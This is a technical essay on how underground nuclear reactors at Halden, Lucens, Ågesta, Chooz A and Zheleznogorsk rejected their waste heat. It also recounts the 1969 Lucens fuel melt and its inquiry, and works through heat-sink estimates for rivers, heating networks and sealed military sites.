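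The mill was large enough to manage that. According to Halden kommune, the local municipality, it used about 1.2 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2018. That is an average of 137 MW, nearly seven times the reactor's thermal power in 2007. Much of the electricity went into grinding wood to pulp between steel discs, which gives off steam that the mill can use for drying. A small customer that depended on the reactor would have been a much worse heat sink, because any change in the operation of one would have disturbed the other.

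The reactor also received its grid electricity through the paper mill, so a power failure there could have stopped the mill from taking steam and cut off the normal supply to the reactor's pumps. IFE had batteries, a large diesel generator and a smaller one in reserve. The IAEA team found that the reactor's safety report did not analyse the effects of a fire, an explosion or toxic materials at the mill. The team also advised IFE to arrange for loudspeakers at the mill to warn workers of a reactor emergency.

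### When the mill took no steam

The heat the reactor had to shed could not always match the heat the mill needed, and any difference had to be dealt with immediately. The third circuit controlled the pressure in the reactor. When more steam left the third circuit, it drew more heat from the second, more heavy water condensed in the transformers, and the reactor's pressure fell. Drawing less steam raised the pressure.

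The operators normally ran the vessel at 240 °C, only 10 °C below the temperature that corresponds to its design pressure of 40 bar. Warming 14 tonnes of heavy water by 10 °C takes about 640 megajoules, which a core at 20 MW produces in roughly half a minute. If the mill had suddenly closed its valve, the operators or their automatic controls would have had to open another route for the steam or shut the reactor down within that time.

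The other route led to the river Tista. The IAEA team writes that the steam could be "dumped to the river", which leaves it unclear what equipment was used. Plants usually use a dump condenser, in which river water flows through metal tubes and the steam condenses on the outside. This keeps the purified water in the plant and adds only heat to the river. Blowing the steam straight into the river is simpler, but it is noisy and wastes 30 tonnes of treated water an hour. Releasing the steam into the air would also have worked, but it would have produced a large white plume.

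A condenser that warmed its cooling water by 10 °C needed about 0.5 cubic metres of river water a second to remove 20 MW. If the Tista was carrying 20 cubic metres a second, a round number chosen for illustration, the heat warmed the river by 0.24 °C once the water had mixed. At a quarter of that flow, the river warmed by just under 1 °C.

Groundwater removed very little of the reactor's heat. DNV GL reports that an average of 25 cubic metres a day leaked into the hall, and that pumps moved it to collecting tanks. If this water had warmed by 10 °C, it would have carried away 12 kW, less than a thousandth of the heat from the core.

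### Cooling after shutdown

By the 6% rule of thumb, Halden's fuel gave off about 1.2 MW of decay heat just after a shutdown from 20 MW. A day later, this had fallen to about 100 kW. The same circuits could remove this heat. The heavy water still circulated and condensed without pumps, but the second circuit needed its two pumps, and the third needed feed water and somewhere to send its steam or warm water.

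The operators also had to cool the vessel slowly, at 10 °C an hour, because decades of neutron exposure had made its steel more brittle and a sudden chill could crack it. Going from 240 to 75 °C therefore took about 16 hours. During that time, the heavy water alone released stored heat at about 170 kW, roughly as much as the decay heat towards the end of the cooldown.

If all cooling had stopped at the moment of shutdown, decay heat would have warmed the heavy water by around 14 °C in the first hour, enough to push its pressure above the design limit. The steel would have delayed this by absorbing part of the heat. A safety valve would then have released steam, but in 2007 the vessel had only one, and the IAEA team worried that it might stick. IFE agreed to add a second the following year.

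If a pipe had broken, the reactor would have lost the heavy water itself, so the builders had put a tube with spray nozzles in the centre of the core to carry emergency water to the fuel. The Norwegian institute that built the plant had studied such accidents before the reactor started. Its *Safeguard Evaluation of the Halden Boiling Water Reactor* (1958) concluded that the pressure system would apparently survive every accident except its own mechanical failure. Half a century later, the IAEA team asked IFE to inspect the vessel's welds more often and to work out what would happen if the vessel suddenly broke.

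The last run ended on 23 February 2018, when IFE shut the reactor down for routine maintenance. On 27 June, IFE's board decided not to restart it. In August 2019, Mjønes described the fuel as sitting in the reactor in water at 70 to 80 °C. After eighteen months the fuel would have been producing only about 10 kW of heat, so the staff may have been heating the vessel to keep the water at that temperature.

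### What people could see outside

The plant was easy to find because its tunnel opened into a fenced yard beside the mill, among offices and workshops, and a chimney stood close against the hillside. The steam must have crossed to the mill in an insulated pipe. IFE held liquid waste in one of three delay tanks and then released it into the river Tista, purifying it first if it was too radioactive. In April 2007, water drained from an experiment raised the tritium release above the level at which IFE had to notify the authorities.

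IFE ran the reactor openly. About 100 organisations in 17 countries supported the research in 2007. School classes visited, the institute held open days and public meetings, and the Swedish environmental agency commented on its environmental impact study. For decades, staff sampled the surroundings for radioactivity, which was what concerned the neighbours and the regulator. Nobody needed to infer the reactor's existence or power from warm water, so the lack of published reports about its heat does not show that the heat was hard to detect.

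The mill would have made the reactor harder to detect. When steam dries paper, its heat leaves the building in warm, damp air and warm waste water, mixed with heat from the mill's machines. Where the reactor's steam replaced steam from a boiler, the mill gave off about as much heat as before and burned less fuel. An observer would have had a better chance of detecting the reactor when the mill was not taking its steam and up to 20 MW was going into the Tista at one place. The mill's fuel purchases would also have been a better clue, since they should have fallen whenever the reactor ran.

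## How Lucens was cooled, and how its cooling failed

Lucens was designed to turn about a fifth of its heat into electricity at full power and, with no factory next door to take it, send the rest to the Broye, a small river in the canton of Vaud. Carbon dioxide carried the heat out of the core. On 21 January 1969 too little of this gas could flow through one fuel element, which melted and burst the tube around it.

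### Three caverns and a gallery

*La surveillance radiologique du site de l'ancienne centrale nucléaire de Lucens* (Estier, 2014) places the plant 2 km south-west of the town, on the left bank of the Broye. Construction began in 1962 and took five years. *Der Traum vom eigenen Reaktor* (Wildi, 2003), a history of the Swiss reactor program based on company and government archives, gives the fullest description of the plant's interior.

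The reactor cavern was 17 m across and 30 m high, somewhat larger than the hall at Halden. Separate passages led from it to the machine cavern (50 by 10 m) and the fuel rod store. The builders brought heavy components in through another tunnel, which they closed with an armoured door that could be welded shut. About 40 m of rock lay above the reactor cavern, and a concrete lining almost 3 m thick covered its walls.

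| Equipment | Place | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor, gas circuit, heat exchanger for making steam | Reactor cavern | Wildi |
| Turbine, generator, auxiliary plant | Machine cavern | Wildi |
| Fuel store | Third cavern | Wildi and Estier |
| Control room | Underground, next to the reactor cavern | Wildi |
| Condenser | Almost certainly the machine cavern | Position of the turbine |
| Cooler for the heavy water | Probably the reactor cavern | Need to contain radioactive water |
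| River intake and outlet | Outside | Use of the Broye |

The position of the condenser matters most for heat rejection. Steam leaving a turbine is at very low pressure and takes up a lot of room, so engineers put the condenser directly under or beside the turbine. Lucens had its turbine inside the hill, unlike the cheaper layout that Blake and colleagues chose, so the cooling water had to go into the hill too. Large pipes must have run between the machine cavern and the open air, through the 100 m access gallery or a separate passage.

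### Gas, steam and heavy water

The core consisted of 73 pressure tubes standing in a tank of heavy water. Each tube held a fuel element of slightly enriched uranium. Blowers circulated carbon dioxide through channels in the fuel elements, where it picked up heat. The hot gas then boiled ordinary water in a heat exchanger, and the steam drove the turbine before condensing.

The builders chose heavy water because rock is expensive to excavate and a heavy-water reactor takes up less space than one that uses graphite. They used many narrow tubes because the alternative was one huge pressure vessel, which no Swiss company could make. The vessel at Calder Hall, a gas-cooled station in Britain, was 22 m long and more than 11 m in diameter, according to Wildi.

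A kilogram of carbon dioxide absorbs only about a quarter as much heat per degree as a kilogram of water. If the gas warmed by 150 °C in the core, an assumed figure, the blowers had to circulate about 170 kg of it a second to remove 28 MW, or a little over 2 kg a second for each tube. They had to maintain that flow for as long as the reactor ran.

The heavy water also needed cooling. Neutrons heated it as they slowed down, as did gamma rays and heat passing through the walls of the pressure tubes. In reactors of this kind, the heavy water typically receives around 5% of the total heat, which would be 1.4 MW at 28 MWt. The tank was not built for high pressure, so the heavy water had to stay below boiling point, too cool to make steam for the turbine. This waste heat therefore needed its own pumps and cooler. If the 28 MWt rating includes all the core's heat, as is usual, the 1.4 MW is already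 part of the 22 MW that the plant had to reject at full power.

### The Broye as heat sink

Estier writes that the designers intended the Broye to supply the reactor's cooling circuits, but she gives neither the flow nor the temperature rise. She also does not say whether the river water passed through the condenser once and returned to the river, or only topped up a cooling tower. A tower removing 22 MW would have evaporated up to 9 litres of water a second. Once-through cooling is more likely, since the plant was small and stood beside the river, and Estier mentions no tower.

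Groundwater could not have been the main heat sink. Engineers measured 5 cubic metres a day seeping into the excavated reactor cavern, regardless of rainfall. Warming that much water by 10 °C takes 2.4 kW, about the power of an electric kettle. The builders still had to add drains, tanks and pumps to remove the seepage, which raised the cost and delayed the work.

With once-through cooling and a temperature rise of 10 °C, the plant needed about 0.5 cubic metres of river water a second to reject 22 MW. If the Broye was carrying 5 cubic metres a second, a round number for illustration, the mixed river would have warmed by about 1 °C. In a dry spell, at 1 cubic metre a second, half the river would have gone through the condenser and the mixed river would have warmed by more than 5 °C.

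The actual effect on the river was probably smaller. In a ten-day test in April and May 1968, the builders raised the reactor to 21 MWt, about three quarters of its rated power. At that power and the same efficiency, about 16.5 MW would have gone into the river. The federal safety authorities had also licensed the reactor only for a limited range of power, because a fuel element of the same type had melted in an earlier experiment.

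The plant also ran too briefly to show much about its long-term effect on the river. On 10 May 1968 the builders handed it over to EOS, an electricity company in western Switzerland. Wildi reports that EOS then ran it almost without a break for three months and had to shut it down in October. Even at an average of 21 MWt, it would have made about 46 gigawatt-hours of heat in those three months, little more than half of what Halden could make in a year. The run fell in the warmer months, so only the test runs in early 1968 and the last day of operation could have affected ice on the river. Lucens does show that a complete power station, with its turbine inside the hill, could run on this arrangement. It is unknown whether people along the Broye would have noticed the warm water after several years.

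### How water got into the gas circuit

A blower's shaft passes through the wall of the gas circuit, and radioactive gas can escape around it. At Lucens, water sealed the gap. Escher Wyss, a Swiss machine builder, supplied the blowers and their seals, which gave trouble from the start. In May 1967 the builders tested the blowers with the reactor off, but had to stop because sealing water had entered the gas circuit. Escher Wyss modified the blowers, but water got in again in October 1968, causing the shutdown.

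The repair took months. Shortly before the restart, the staff noticed that the air in the circuit was unusually damp, and used a drying system to bring the humidity back to normal. But several litres of water had already collected in the fuel elements, the lowest point of the circuit, and had stood there for weeks. The water corroded the metal inside, and drying the gas could not remove the corrosion products, which narrowed some of the gas channels.

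The official inquiry, which Wildi quotes at length, blamed the sealing water for the moisture. Estier attributes it to humidity in the cavern, which would make the accident partly a result of building underground. The inquiry's explanation is stronger. Investigators found the corrosion when they took the fuel elements apart, and later experiments confirmed that water must have collected in some of them between October and January. Damp air would have had difficulty supplying that water. A cubic metre of saturated air at 15 °C holds about 13 g, so nearly 80 cubic metres would have had to enter the circuit and lose all their moisture to leave one litre. Cavern air may have added a little while the blowers were open for repair, but the same seals could have failed in a plant on the surface.

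One clear warning about the fuel had come in November 1966, when researchers at Würenlingen, the Swiss reactor research centre, tested a Lucens element in their reactor Diorit. When they raised the power and the gas temperature, the element overheated and melted. Diorit was out of service for more than two years. The researchers traced the failure to the element's design, but by then the Lucens reactor was largely installed, and the safety authorities allowed the builders to use the elements unchanged within the limited power range.

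### The accident of 21 January 1969

The operators began starting the reactor at 4 a.m., and the first sustained chain reaction came at 4:23, according to the Swiss National Museum. The operators raised the power in steps, to 9 MW during the day and to 12 MW by 5:14 p.m. They followed the operating rules, and every reading was within its limits.

The narrowed channels let through enough gas to cool the reactor at 9 MW but not at 12 MW. The temperature rise of the gas in a channel is proportional to the heat it picks up divided by the flow. If corrosion halves the flow, the gas warms by twice as much, and raising the reactor from 9 to 12 MW adds another third unless the blowers also speed up. The heating also reduces the flow in the hot channel further, because hot gas expands and meets more resistance, so more of the gas goes through the cooler channels next to it.

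The staff could not see this happening because element 59, the one that failed, had no temperature sensor that could warn the control room. To save money, the builders had not fitted every element with its own sensor. The temperature of all the gas leaving the core would have helped little, because one element out of 73 contributes only about 1.4% of the heat and even a badly overheated one barely changes the average.

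The most corroded part of element 59 became so hot that its magnesium melted and closed the channel completely. The museum gives the temperature as 600 °C, which must be approximate, because pure magnesium melts at 650 °C. With no gas flowing there, the uranium melted as well. Investigators concluded that one channel had held a column of liquid metal, with the heavy uranium at the bottom and magnesium on top. The element's other channels then melted, and the whole element caught fire. Carbon dioxide does not put out burning magnesium, because the magnesium can take oxygen from the gas.

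The pressure tube around the element burst and released hot gas and molten metal into the tank of heavy water. According to Wildi, the pressure broke all five membranes that protected the tank against bursting, while Estier mentions only one broken safety device. Heavy water, melted fuel and contaminated gas shot into the cavern. At 5.20 the reactor shut itself down, and dozens of alarms came on in the control room at almost the same time.

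Accounts differ on the order of events. Estier places the explosions a few seconds after the shutdown, while the museum places them before it. Swissinfo writes that the burst tube created a surge in power. In Wildi's sequence, taken from the inquiry, the cooling failed first, while the reactor was running at a power the operators had chosen, well below the plant's rating. The physical evidence fits this sequence, because the corrosion began weeks before the burst.

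The operators could not tell whether the control rods had gone in or which instruments still worked. By the 6% rule, decay heat just after shutdown would have been about 0.7 MW. It would have dropped quickly, because the reactor had run for only thirteen hours after a three-month break. Estier writes that the staff took suitable emergency measures and kept the plant stable, but does not say which circuit removed the decay heat.

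### The inquiry

The official report came out in June 1979, ten years after the accident. Andreas Fritzsche, the technical director of the research institute at Würenlingen, led the commission and wrote the report. The report attributed the accident to several independent faults that happened to coincide. It concluded that nobody could have foreseen the primary cause, and that the mechanism behind the Diorit failure had played no part at Lucens.

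Wildi accepts the commission's technical reconstruction but doubts its verdict on the people responsible. Most of its members also belonged to the bodies that had licensed the plant, and another had headed research at Escher Wyss. The report states that the seals had worked without problems during testing, although seal problems had stopped the trial of May 1967. Rudolf Meier, who worked at Würenlingen at the time, told Wildi that after the Diorit test an accident at Lucens was only a matter of time.

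Meier's point is convincing about the fuel, because the test had shown that an element could melt if it overheated. But to predict this accident, someone would also have had to realise that leaked water was lying in the elements. The staff knew that the seals leaked, but treated the leaks as an operational nuisance rather than a danger to the reactor.

### What the rock held back and what leaked

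The reactor cavern kept most of the radioactivity inside, but it was not airtight, despite the builders' several attempts to seal it. By about six o'clock, radioactivity was rising in the other underground rooms, and at 6.15 the control room staff had to put on masks. Operators switched off the ventilation to keep contaminated air from leaving the hill. Two men drove through the surrounding villages all night taking measurements, and found only a very small increase in radioactivity.

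The concrete lining probably did more than the rock to contain the radioactivity. Wildi notes that the lining would have met the safety requirements for an above-ground reactor building, and concludes that the expensive cavern was unnecessary. The designers expected the rock to absorb the gas pressure after an accident, but this meant radioactivity could escape in the seepage water, so the water had to be filtered. The rock, a porous molasse, could trap radioactive atoms, as its supporters had hoped, but the museum reports that small amounts of gas escaped through it.

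Tritium from the heavy water accounted for most of the public's exposure. The 1979 report put the highest dose at 0.05 mSv, about what a person receives from natural sources in a week. According to Estier, the tritium escaped when staff relieved the pressure in the containment and when they ventilated the cavern to dry it over the following weeks. They could keep the tritium in for a time by stopping the ventilation, but they had to let some of it out to dry the cavern and work there.

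About 5 tonnes of heavy water had left the tank. Staff recovered most of it, but an estimated 200 kg went into the surrounding rock with leaking carbon dioxide during the first three days. That water contained about 30 curies of tritium. Estier estimates that about 1 curie remained by 2014. Tritium loses half its radioactivity every 12.3 years, so decay alone would have left about 2.4 curies. The difference may have seeped away, but both numbers are rough because they rest on interviews with the plant's former director.

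Some of the tritium still comes out with the drainage water. Until 2010 this water usually contained 10 to 20 becquerels per litre, compared with no more than about 3 in ordinary surface water. In February 2012, more than forty years after the accident, one sample reached 230, still far below the legal limit of 12,000. The health office had 200 additional analyses done within three months and traced a steady leak to the drain under the reactor cavern, but never found the cause of the peak. It also tested water, sediment and plants from the river Broye and found no radioactivity that it could attribute to the reactor. These tests cannot show whether the reactor warmed the river in 1968, because waste heat is gone within days.

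Workers had dismantled the reactor by the end of 1971. Its owners considered storing radioactive waste in the empty caverns but gave up the idea, partly because the rock was too damp. In the early 1990s they filled the reactor cavern and the fuel store with concrete. The machine cavern, where the turbine had stood, now holds collections from the museums, libraries and archives of the canton of Vaud.

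## What other reactors and design studies in rock show

Sweden and France also ran power reactors in rock, at Ågesta and Chooz. Both plants had their turbines outside, so Lucens and Zheleznogorsk did not have to put theirs underground. Both also sent their waste heat outside the rock. The main exceptions to this are US Army plans for shelters that had to run for days or weeks sealed off from the surface.

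### Ågesta

Ågesta supplied electricity and heat to Farsta, a suburb of Stockholm, from 1964 to 1974. Vattenfall's *Ågesta power plant*, a history by the Swedish state power company that ran it, explains that the plant had to be close to the homes it heated, and that the builders put much of it in rock for safety. The reactor hall was 49 m high, 45 m long and 17 m wide, and was lined with steel plating. If it was a plain box, its volume was about 37,000 cubic metres, eight times that of the hall at Halden. The turbine hall and a cooling tower stood outside.

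The reactor produced 65 MWt at first and 80 MWt later. Leppänen's *A Review of District Heating Reactor Technology* gives its output as 10 to 12 MW of electricity and 55 to 68 MW of heat for the suburb. The lower figures add up to 65 MW and the higher ones to 80 MW, so in cold weather the heating network could take nearly all the heat that the turbine did not convert.

At Ågesta, water from the heating network cooled the turbine's condenser. It returned from the suburb at 55 to 60 °C and left the plant at 78 to 115 °C, depending on the season. By the heat formula, carrying 68 MW required a flow of 0.3 to 0.7 cubic metres a second. Supplying heat reduced the electrical output, as it did at ADE-2, and Ågesta converted only 15% of its reactor's heat into electricity.

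The cooling tower let the reactor run at full power in summer, when Farsta needed little heat. If the tower worked by evaporation, as most do, shedding 68 MW would have evaporated up to 28 litres of water a second and produced a white cloud on cool, damp days. Ågesta therefore needed a large structure in the open air instead of a river.

The rock took up very little of the heat. The U.S. Army's *Utilization of Nuclear Power Plants in Underground Installations* (1963), a manual for military engineers, mentions an underground plant in Sweden, almost certainly Ågesta. The plant's designers expected to heat the building only for the first two years, because after that the surrounding rock would be as warm as the plant and would stop drawing heat from the rooms.

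The same designers expected a rock housing to cost less in the long run than a building on the surface. According to Vattenfall, the whole project was planned to cost 50 million kronor and ended up costing 230 million, but the rock was probably not the main reason for the increase. The builders started blasting in 1957, before anyone had chosen between a pressure vessel and pressure tubes, and strict requirements for materials and leak-tightness also raised the cost.

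### Chooz A

Chooz A was much larger. According to ASN, the French nuclear safety authority, it stood near the Belgian border, supplied electricity to France and Belgium from 1967 to 1991, and was France's first pressurised water reactor, a type that keeps the water in the core under enough pressure not to boil. The World Nuclear Association's *Chooz A (Ardennes)* lists its capacity as 1,040 MWt, 320 MWe gross and 305 MWe net. Its heat output was about 35 times that of Lucens and roughly half that of one Zheleznogorsk reactor at its later power.

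Nuclear Engineering International's *Excavating Chooz A* describes two caverns 60 m inside a hillside, one for the reactor and one for its auxiliary equipment. The designers chose this layout because the hard schist could contain a leak and resist pressure. A steep gallery of pipes led to buildings at the top of the hill, 200 m above, where tanks held water for emergency cooling. A 200 m column of water exerts about 20 bar of pressure at its foot, so gravity alone could drive this water into the reactor.

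The turbines at Chooz were outside the hill. NS Energy's *Chooz B nuclear power plant* lists the machine room and the pumping station among the outlying buildings, which EDF, the French power company, had finished dismantling by 2004. Chooz lies on the Meuse, and the pumping station is consistent with the plant drawing its cooling water from the river. Steam pipes carried the heat out of the hill, so the condensers' cooling water did not have to enter the hill.

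At full power, Chooz A converted 320 of its 1,040 MW of heat into electricity and released the other 720 MW or so into the Meuse. If the cooling water warmed by 10 °C, removing that heat took 17 cubic metres of water a second. If the river was carrying 100 cubic metres a second, a round number for illustration, it warmed by 1.7 °C once the water had mixed. Chooz A generated 40.3 terawatt-hours of electricity over its lifetime. At a constant efficiency, it would have rejected an average of about 430 MW of heat over 24 years, including the time it stood idle.

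### Siting studies of the 1970s

American interest in underground reactors grew in the early 1970s, when power companies expected to build many nuclear plants and were running out of acceptable sites. The Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation, studied the idea for the California Institute of Technology. Its report, *Underground nuclear power plant siting* (1972), counted four small reactors in Europe, all only partly underground. *Underground siting is a nuclear option* (1976), by a consulting group with American and Swedish members, named four: Halden, Ågesta, Chooz and Lucens. Zheleznogorsk, which the Soviet Union kept secret, was not among them. Western engineers therefore had little experience to draw on, and none with a plant as large as those they wanted to bury.

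The design studies differed in how much of the plant they put in the rock. Blake and colleagues write that earlier studies had placed all the components in caverns. In a journal article on the Aerospace work, Watson, Kammer and colleagues (1975) proposed several cavities for the major parts of a large plant. The Aerospace team had left the question of burying only the reactor for separate, later work, so its first layouts presumably put more than the reactor underground. A 1976 California law required the state's energy commission to study two concepts, one with soil heaped over the reactor and the other with caverns. *Conceptual design and estimated cost of nuclear power plants in mined caverns*, which came out of the commission's study, covers a plant with its reactor and principal systems in rock.

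Blake and colleagues made the strongest argument for keeping the turbines at the surface, because they calculated what the pipes would have to carry. In their 1,100 MWe plant, about 1.8 tonnes of steam a second carried all the heat from the reactor to the turbines through two pipes 1.1 m across, losing less than 1% of its pressure on the way. The condensers needed up to fifty times that mass of cooling water, all of which would have had to travel down and back up if the turbines were at the bottom. At their assumed electricity price of 0.6 cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra pumping cost for buried turbines is equivalent to about 72 MW of continuous power.

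Estimates of the added cost range widely, partly because the studies counted different things. The Aerospace team found that digging and lining the caverns would cost a small percentage of what a comparable surface plant would. Blake and colleagues put the total added cost of their refilled pit at considerably less than 5%. They preferred a pit partly because bolting the roof and walls of a cavern was expensive. European experience, especially in Norway, suggested that bolts made up 10 to 30% of construction cost.

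Norwegian engineers were less optimistic. Løken, Bakke and Gløersen (1979) summarised a mid-1970s study of a large nuclear plant in rock cavities and concluded that existing technology was good enough, but that the extra cost would be "substantial" and the work would take significantly longer than on the surface. The delay alone could explain much of the difference. At an assumed interest rate of 8%, delaying a nearly finished plant by one year adds about 8% to its cost, more than Blake and colleagues allowed for the entire cost of burial.

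Løken and colleagues also found that a cavern would not significantly reduce the immediate radiological effects of the worst accidents unless the designers added special measures. The gas leak at Lucens supports this finding. The finding casts doubt on the main reason for going underground, which was the Aerospace team's suggestion that rock might greatly reduce the distance needed between a plant and a city, or even make it unnecessary. The Norwegians did find that rock made the plant much less vulnerable to certain external effects, but they warned that nobody had a method for estimating how likely rock was to fall from the roof.

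The 1976 consultants thought an underground plant could make economic sense, but only if engineers designed it for its site instead of burying a plant meant for the surface. They hoped to develop commercial projects, so their view of the cost calls for caution. Their design advice is more convincing, since Ågesta supplied heat to a nearby suburb and Chooz A made use of the height of its hill.

### Reactors built only for heating

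A reactor that only heats buildings has no turbine and no condenser, so in normal use those buildings are its heat sink. Swedish and Finnish engineers developed an underground reactor of this kind, SECURE, in 1976 and 1977. Leppänen describes a 200 MWt version that would have supplied heat at 95 °C. The core, its cooling circuit and the safety equipment would have been in a rock cavern. The heat exchangers for the city's heating network would have been in a building above ground, beside a small cooling tower for residual heat after a normal shutdown.

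SECURE also had a heat store underground, a pool of 1,200 cubic metres of water around the core that could absorb the decay heat for at least 24 hours. This is plausible, because a 200 MWt reactor gives off roughly 100 to 150 gigajoules in the first day after shutdown, which would warm that much water by 20 to 30 °C. If steam escaped in an accident, the cold cavern walls would help to condense it, so the designers left out the water sprays used in an ordinary containment. If all cooling failed, they expected the core to stay under water for one to two weeks. The pool and the rock were meant for emergencies and could not have absorbed the 200 MW produced in normal operation for even a day.

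Nobody built SECURE, but the Finnish company Steady Energy is developing a small heating reactor for an underground hall. *An underground plant concept was created for Steady Energy's small nuclear power* (Sweco, 2025) describes the layout, which the engineering firm prepared in 2024 and 2025 without a specific site. The designers keep pipe runs short because a larger hall costs more and the hall is hard to extend later, but safety rules require duplicate pipe connections, which take up a lot of space. Topias Siren, who leads Sweco's rock design, calls underground construction in Finland "extremely cost-effective" because the old bedrock forms a natural roof. That may be true of the hall, but Sweco is working for the developer, and nobody has built the plant yet.

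A city is a less dependable heat sink than a river. Leppänen writes that heating demand falls so far in summer that the SECURE team planned on the equivalent of only 182 days a year at full power. An operator can turn a reactor down then, but a plant that has to run at the same power all year would need a second heat sink, as Ågesta did. The customers also need boilers, as the city near ADE-2 does. An earlier Finnish study paired a 100 MWt heating reactor with two 75 MW oil boilers, which would also have helped on the coldest days.

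### Heat sinks inside the rock

In the plants and designs below, the final heat sink for normal running was outside the rock.

| Plant or design | In the rock or pit | Outside or above | Final heat sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ågesta | Reactor | Turbine hall, cooling tower | Heating network, or the air |
| Chooz A | Reactor, steam generators, auxiliary equipment | Turbine hall, pumping station | The Meuse |
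| Livermore design, 1973 | Reactor, steam generators | Turbines, condensers | Air or surface water |
| SECURE | Reactor, cooling circuit, safety equipment | Heat exchangers, small cooling tower | Heating network |
| Steady Energy | Reactor hall | Customers' heating pipes | Heating network |

Military planners had to design for command posts that might close themselves off completely during a nuclear attack, when a river intake or cooling tower might not survive. The 1963 U.S. Army manual calls the heat sink "the major problem of a hardened nuclear-fueled plant", especially while the site is sealed. According to the manual, the sink also has to absorb the heat from the installation's electronic equipment, which could be considerable. If a sealed site generates its own electricity and uses it inside, all the reactor's heat stays in the rock. At 17% efficiency, a 5 MW electrical load means about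 29 MW of heat.

Cooling equipment can be put underground and still use outside air, but a National Academy of Sciences study of radar sites, which the manual summarises, found that a nuclear plant with an underground cooling tower would spend about a fifth of its energy blowing air through it. Engineers who considered a reactor for a bunker near Fort Ritchie in Maryland, where water was short, proposed letting the steam leave the turbine without condensing it. This would have cut the water requirement from 3,500 to 150 US gallons a minute (about 220 to 9.5 litres a second), because a litre of water absorbs far more heat when it boils away than when it warms by a few degrees. It would also have reduced the plant's efficiency to 17%, and the plant would still have needed somewhere to discharge the steam.

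The Army considered storing a power plant's waste heat in the surrounding rock. *Field test of a steam condenser heat sink concept*, by Quinn, Aamot and Greenberg, reports a test of the idea, which was to send exhaust steam into tunnels where the walls would condense it and absorb the heat. The concept was for a temporary load, and a simple conduction estimate shows why. If 30 MW of steam at 100 °C enters tunnels in granite that starts at 10 °C, each square metre of wall can absorb about 290 megajoules in two weeks. The tunnels therefore need some 120,000 square metres of wall, or roughly 8 km of tunnel 5 m across. Because the rock absorbs heat more slowly as it warms, lasting four times as long takes about twice the wall area.

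Stored water is easier to use. The U.S. Army's *Heating, Ventilation, and Air Conditioning of Hardened Installation* (1986) tells designers to send waste heat to the atmosphere in normal operation and to a protected sink when the site is sealed. Researchers had looked at chilled brine, ice, soil and rock as sinks, but the systems the Army had built and tested successfully used water or a water-glycol mixture.

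A reservoir would have to hold about 170,000 cubic metres of water, a cube 56 m on a side, to absorb 30 MW of heat for two weeks while warming by 50 °C. To do so for a year, it would need 4.5 million cubic metres, almost two thirds of the space excavated at Zheleznogorsk.

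## What the warm water did to the Yenisei

At their later power, the three reactors at Zheleznogorsk together put about 5,400 MW of heat into the Yenisei on a winter day. The claim that this heat kept part of the river free of ice is plausible for the first nine winters, from 1958–59 to 1966–67. In 1967 a hydroelectric dam upstream of Krasnoyarsk began releasing water that stays above freezing all winter, and the dam has been the main cause of the open water since then. Hydrologists who study the river's ice do not separate the reactors' heat from the dam's. No winter temperature record from near the outfall has been found for the years when AD and ADE-1 ran, nor has any eyewitness account of the ice there.

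### The frozen river before 1967

The Yenisei's natural flow was low in winter. At a gauge 7 km upstream of Krasnoyarsk, it averaged 597 cubic metres a second in January and 491 in March between 1902 and 1966, compared with 8,930 in June, after the snow had melted (Waters, Compton and colleagues, *Releases of Radionuclides to Surface Waters at Krasnoyarsk-26 and Tomsk-7*, 1999). The air at Krasnoyarsk averages −18 °C in January.

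The river froze in an unusual order. *Оценка и прогнозирование ледового режима в современных климатических условиях* (Zemilova, 2023), a master's thesis on the ice of the Yenisei and the Angara, explains that drifting ice first jammed at a few places and formed bridges from bank to bank. The water between the bridges stayed open longer. One bridge formed near the village of Atamanovo, 83 km below Krasnoyarsk, usually between 4 and 11 November. At Kazachinskoye, much further downstream, the river did not freeze over until 21 to 24 November.

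Atamanovo matters because it is close to the reactors' outfall, although published distances conflict. Waters and colleagues put the main discharge point 85 km below the dam and the plant about 38 km below Krasnoyarsk. They put the Angara's mouth 245 km below the site in one passage and 255 km in another. By Zemilova's river distances, the Angara's mouth is 325 km below the Krasnoyarsk gauge, so the outfall should be 70 to 80 km below that gauge, a short way upstream of Atamanovo. Since the gauge is about 40 km below the dam, the outfall would be 110 to 120 km below the dam. The 85 km may be a distance from Krasnoyarsk, not the dam.

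The reactors therefore discharged hot water just upstream of one of the first places to freeze. But their heat may not have been enough to stop the ice bridge from forming. Melting a kilogram of ice takes 334 kilojoules, so 4,000 MW from AD and ADE-1 could melt about 12 tonnes a second. In November the river carried an average of 967 tonnes of water a second. If more than about 1.2% of that was drifting slush, some of the slush would have passed the outfall unmelted and could have jammed at Atamanovo as before. Later in the winter, once the river upstream had frozen over, less ice would have drifted down and more of the heat could have kept water open.

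Zemilova does not say which years her average dates cover, so they may include winters when the reactors were running. A list of freezing dates at Atamanovo for each year from 1950 to 1966 would be the most direct test. One may exist, because Waters and colleagues reproduce daily water levels from near the village for 1966 and 1973, and gauge staff often recorded ice as well. If the ice bridge began to form later in the season after August 1958, or stopped forming, the reactors would be the obvious explanation.

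Shaparev, Tokarev and Yakubailik (2022), in *Fogs on the Yenisei River, Krasnoyarsk, Russia*, write that ice covered the river before the dam was built, so steam fog did not form. They study the dam's effect and do not discuss the reactors. Their general description would be consistent with a few kilometres of open water near the outfall, which would have steamed visibly on a cold, still day.

### Why the dam releases warm water in winter

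Fresh water is densest at about 4 °C. As a deep lake cools in autumn, the chilled surface water sinks and warmer water replaces it, until the lake is close to 4 °C from top to bottom. Further cooling makes the surface water lighter, so it stays on top and freezes. The ice slows heat loss, and the water below stays slightly above freezing.

The Krasnoyarsk reservoir is large enough for this to have a considerable effect. Zemilova reports that it has a volume of 73.3 cubic kilometres, an average depth of 36.5 m and an area of 2,000 square kilometres, and that it was filled between spring 1967 and August 1970. The dam is more than 120 m high. Its turbines draw water from below the ice, and Shaparev and colleagues report that the released water varies between 2 and 12 °C over the year. On the morning of 11 January 2020, the river at Krasnoyarsk was at 3 °C, and the air was at about −18 °C later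 that day.

The heat in that water is left over from summer. If the full reservoir cools by 1 °C over five months, it gives up heat at an average rate of about 24,000 MW, more than four times what the reactors put into the river. Part of this heat escapes through the ice and part leaves with water passing through the dam.

The dam also increased the winter flow. From 1967 to 1986 the January average was 2,356 cubic metres a second, nearly four times the natural flow, because the operators store water from the spring flood and use it to generate power in winter. Shaparev and colleagues give 3,000 cubic metres a second as a typical flow. At that flow, the river carries about 12,500 MW of heat for each degree above freezing. If the three reactors had put their entire 6,000 MWt into the river, with nothing going to electricity or city heating, they would have warmed it by about 0.5 °C once the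 water had mixed.

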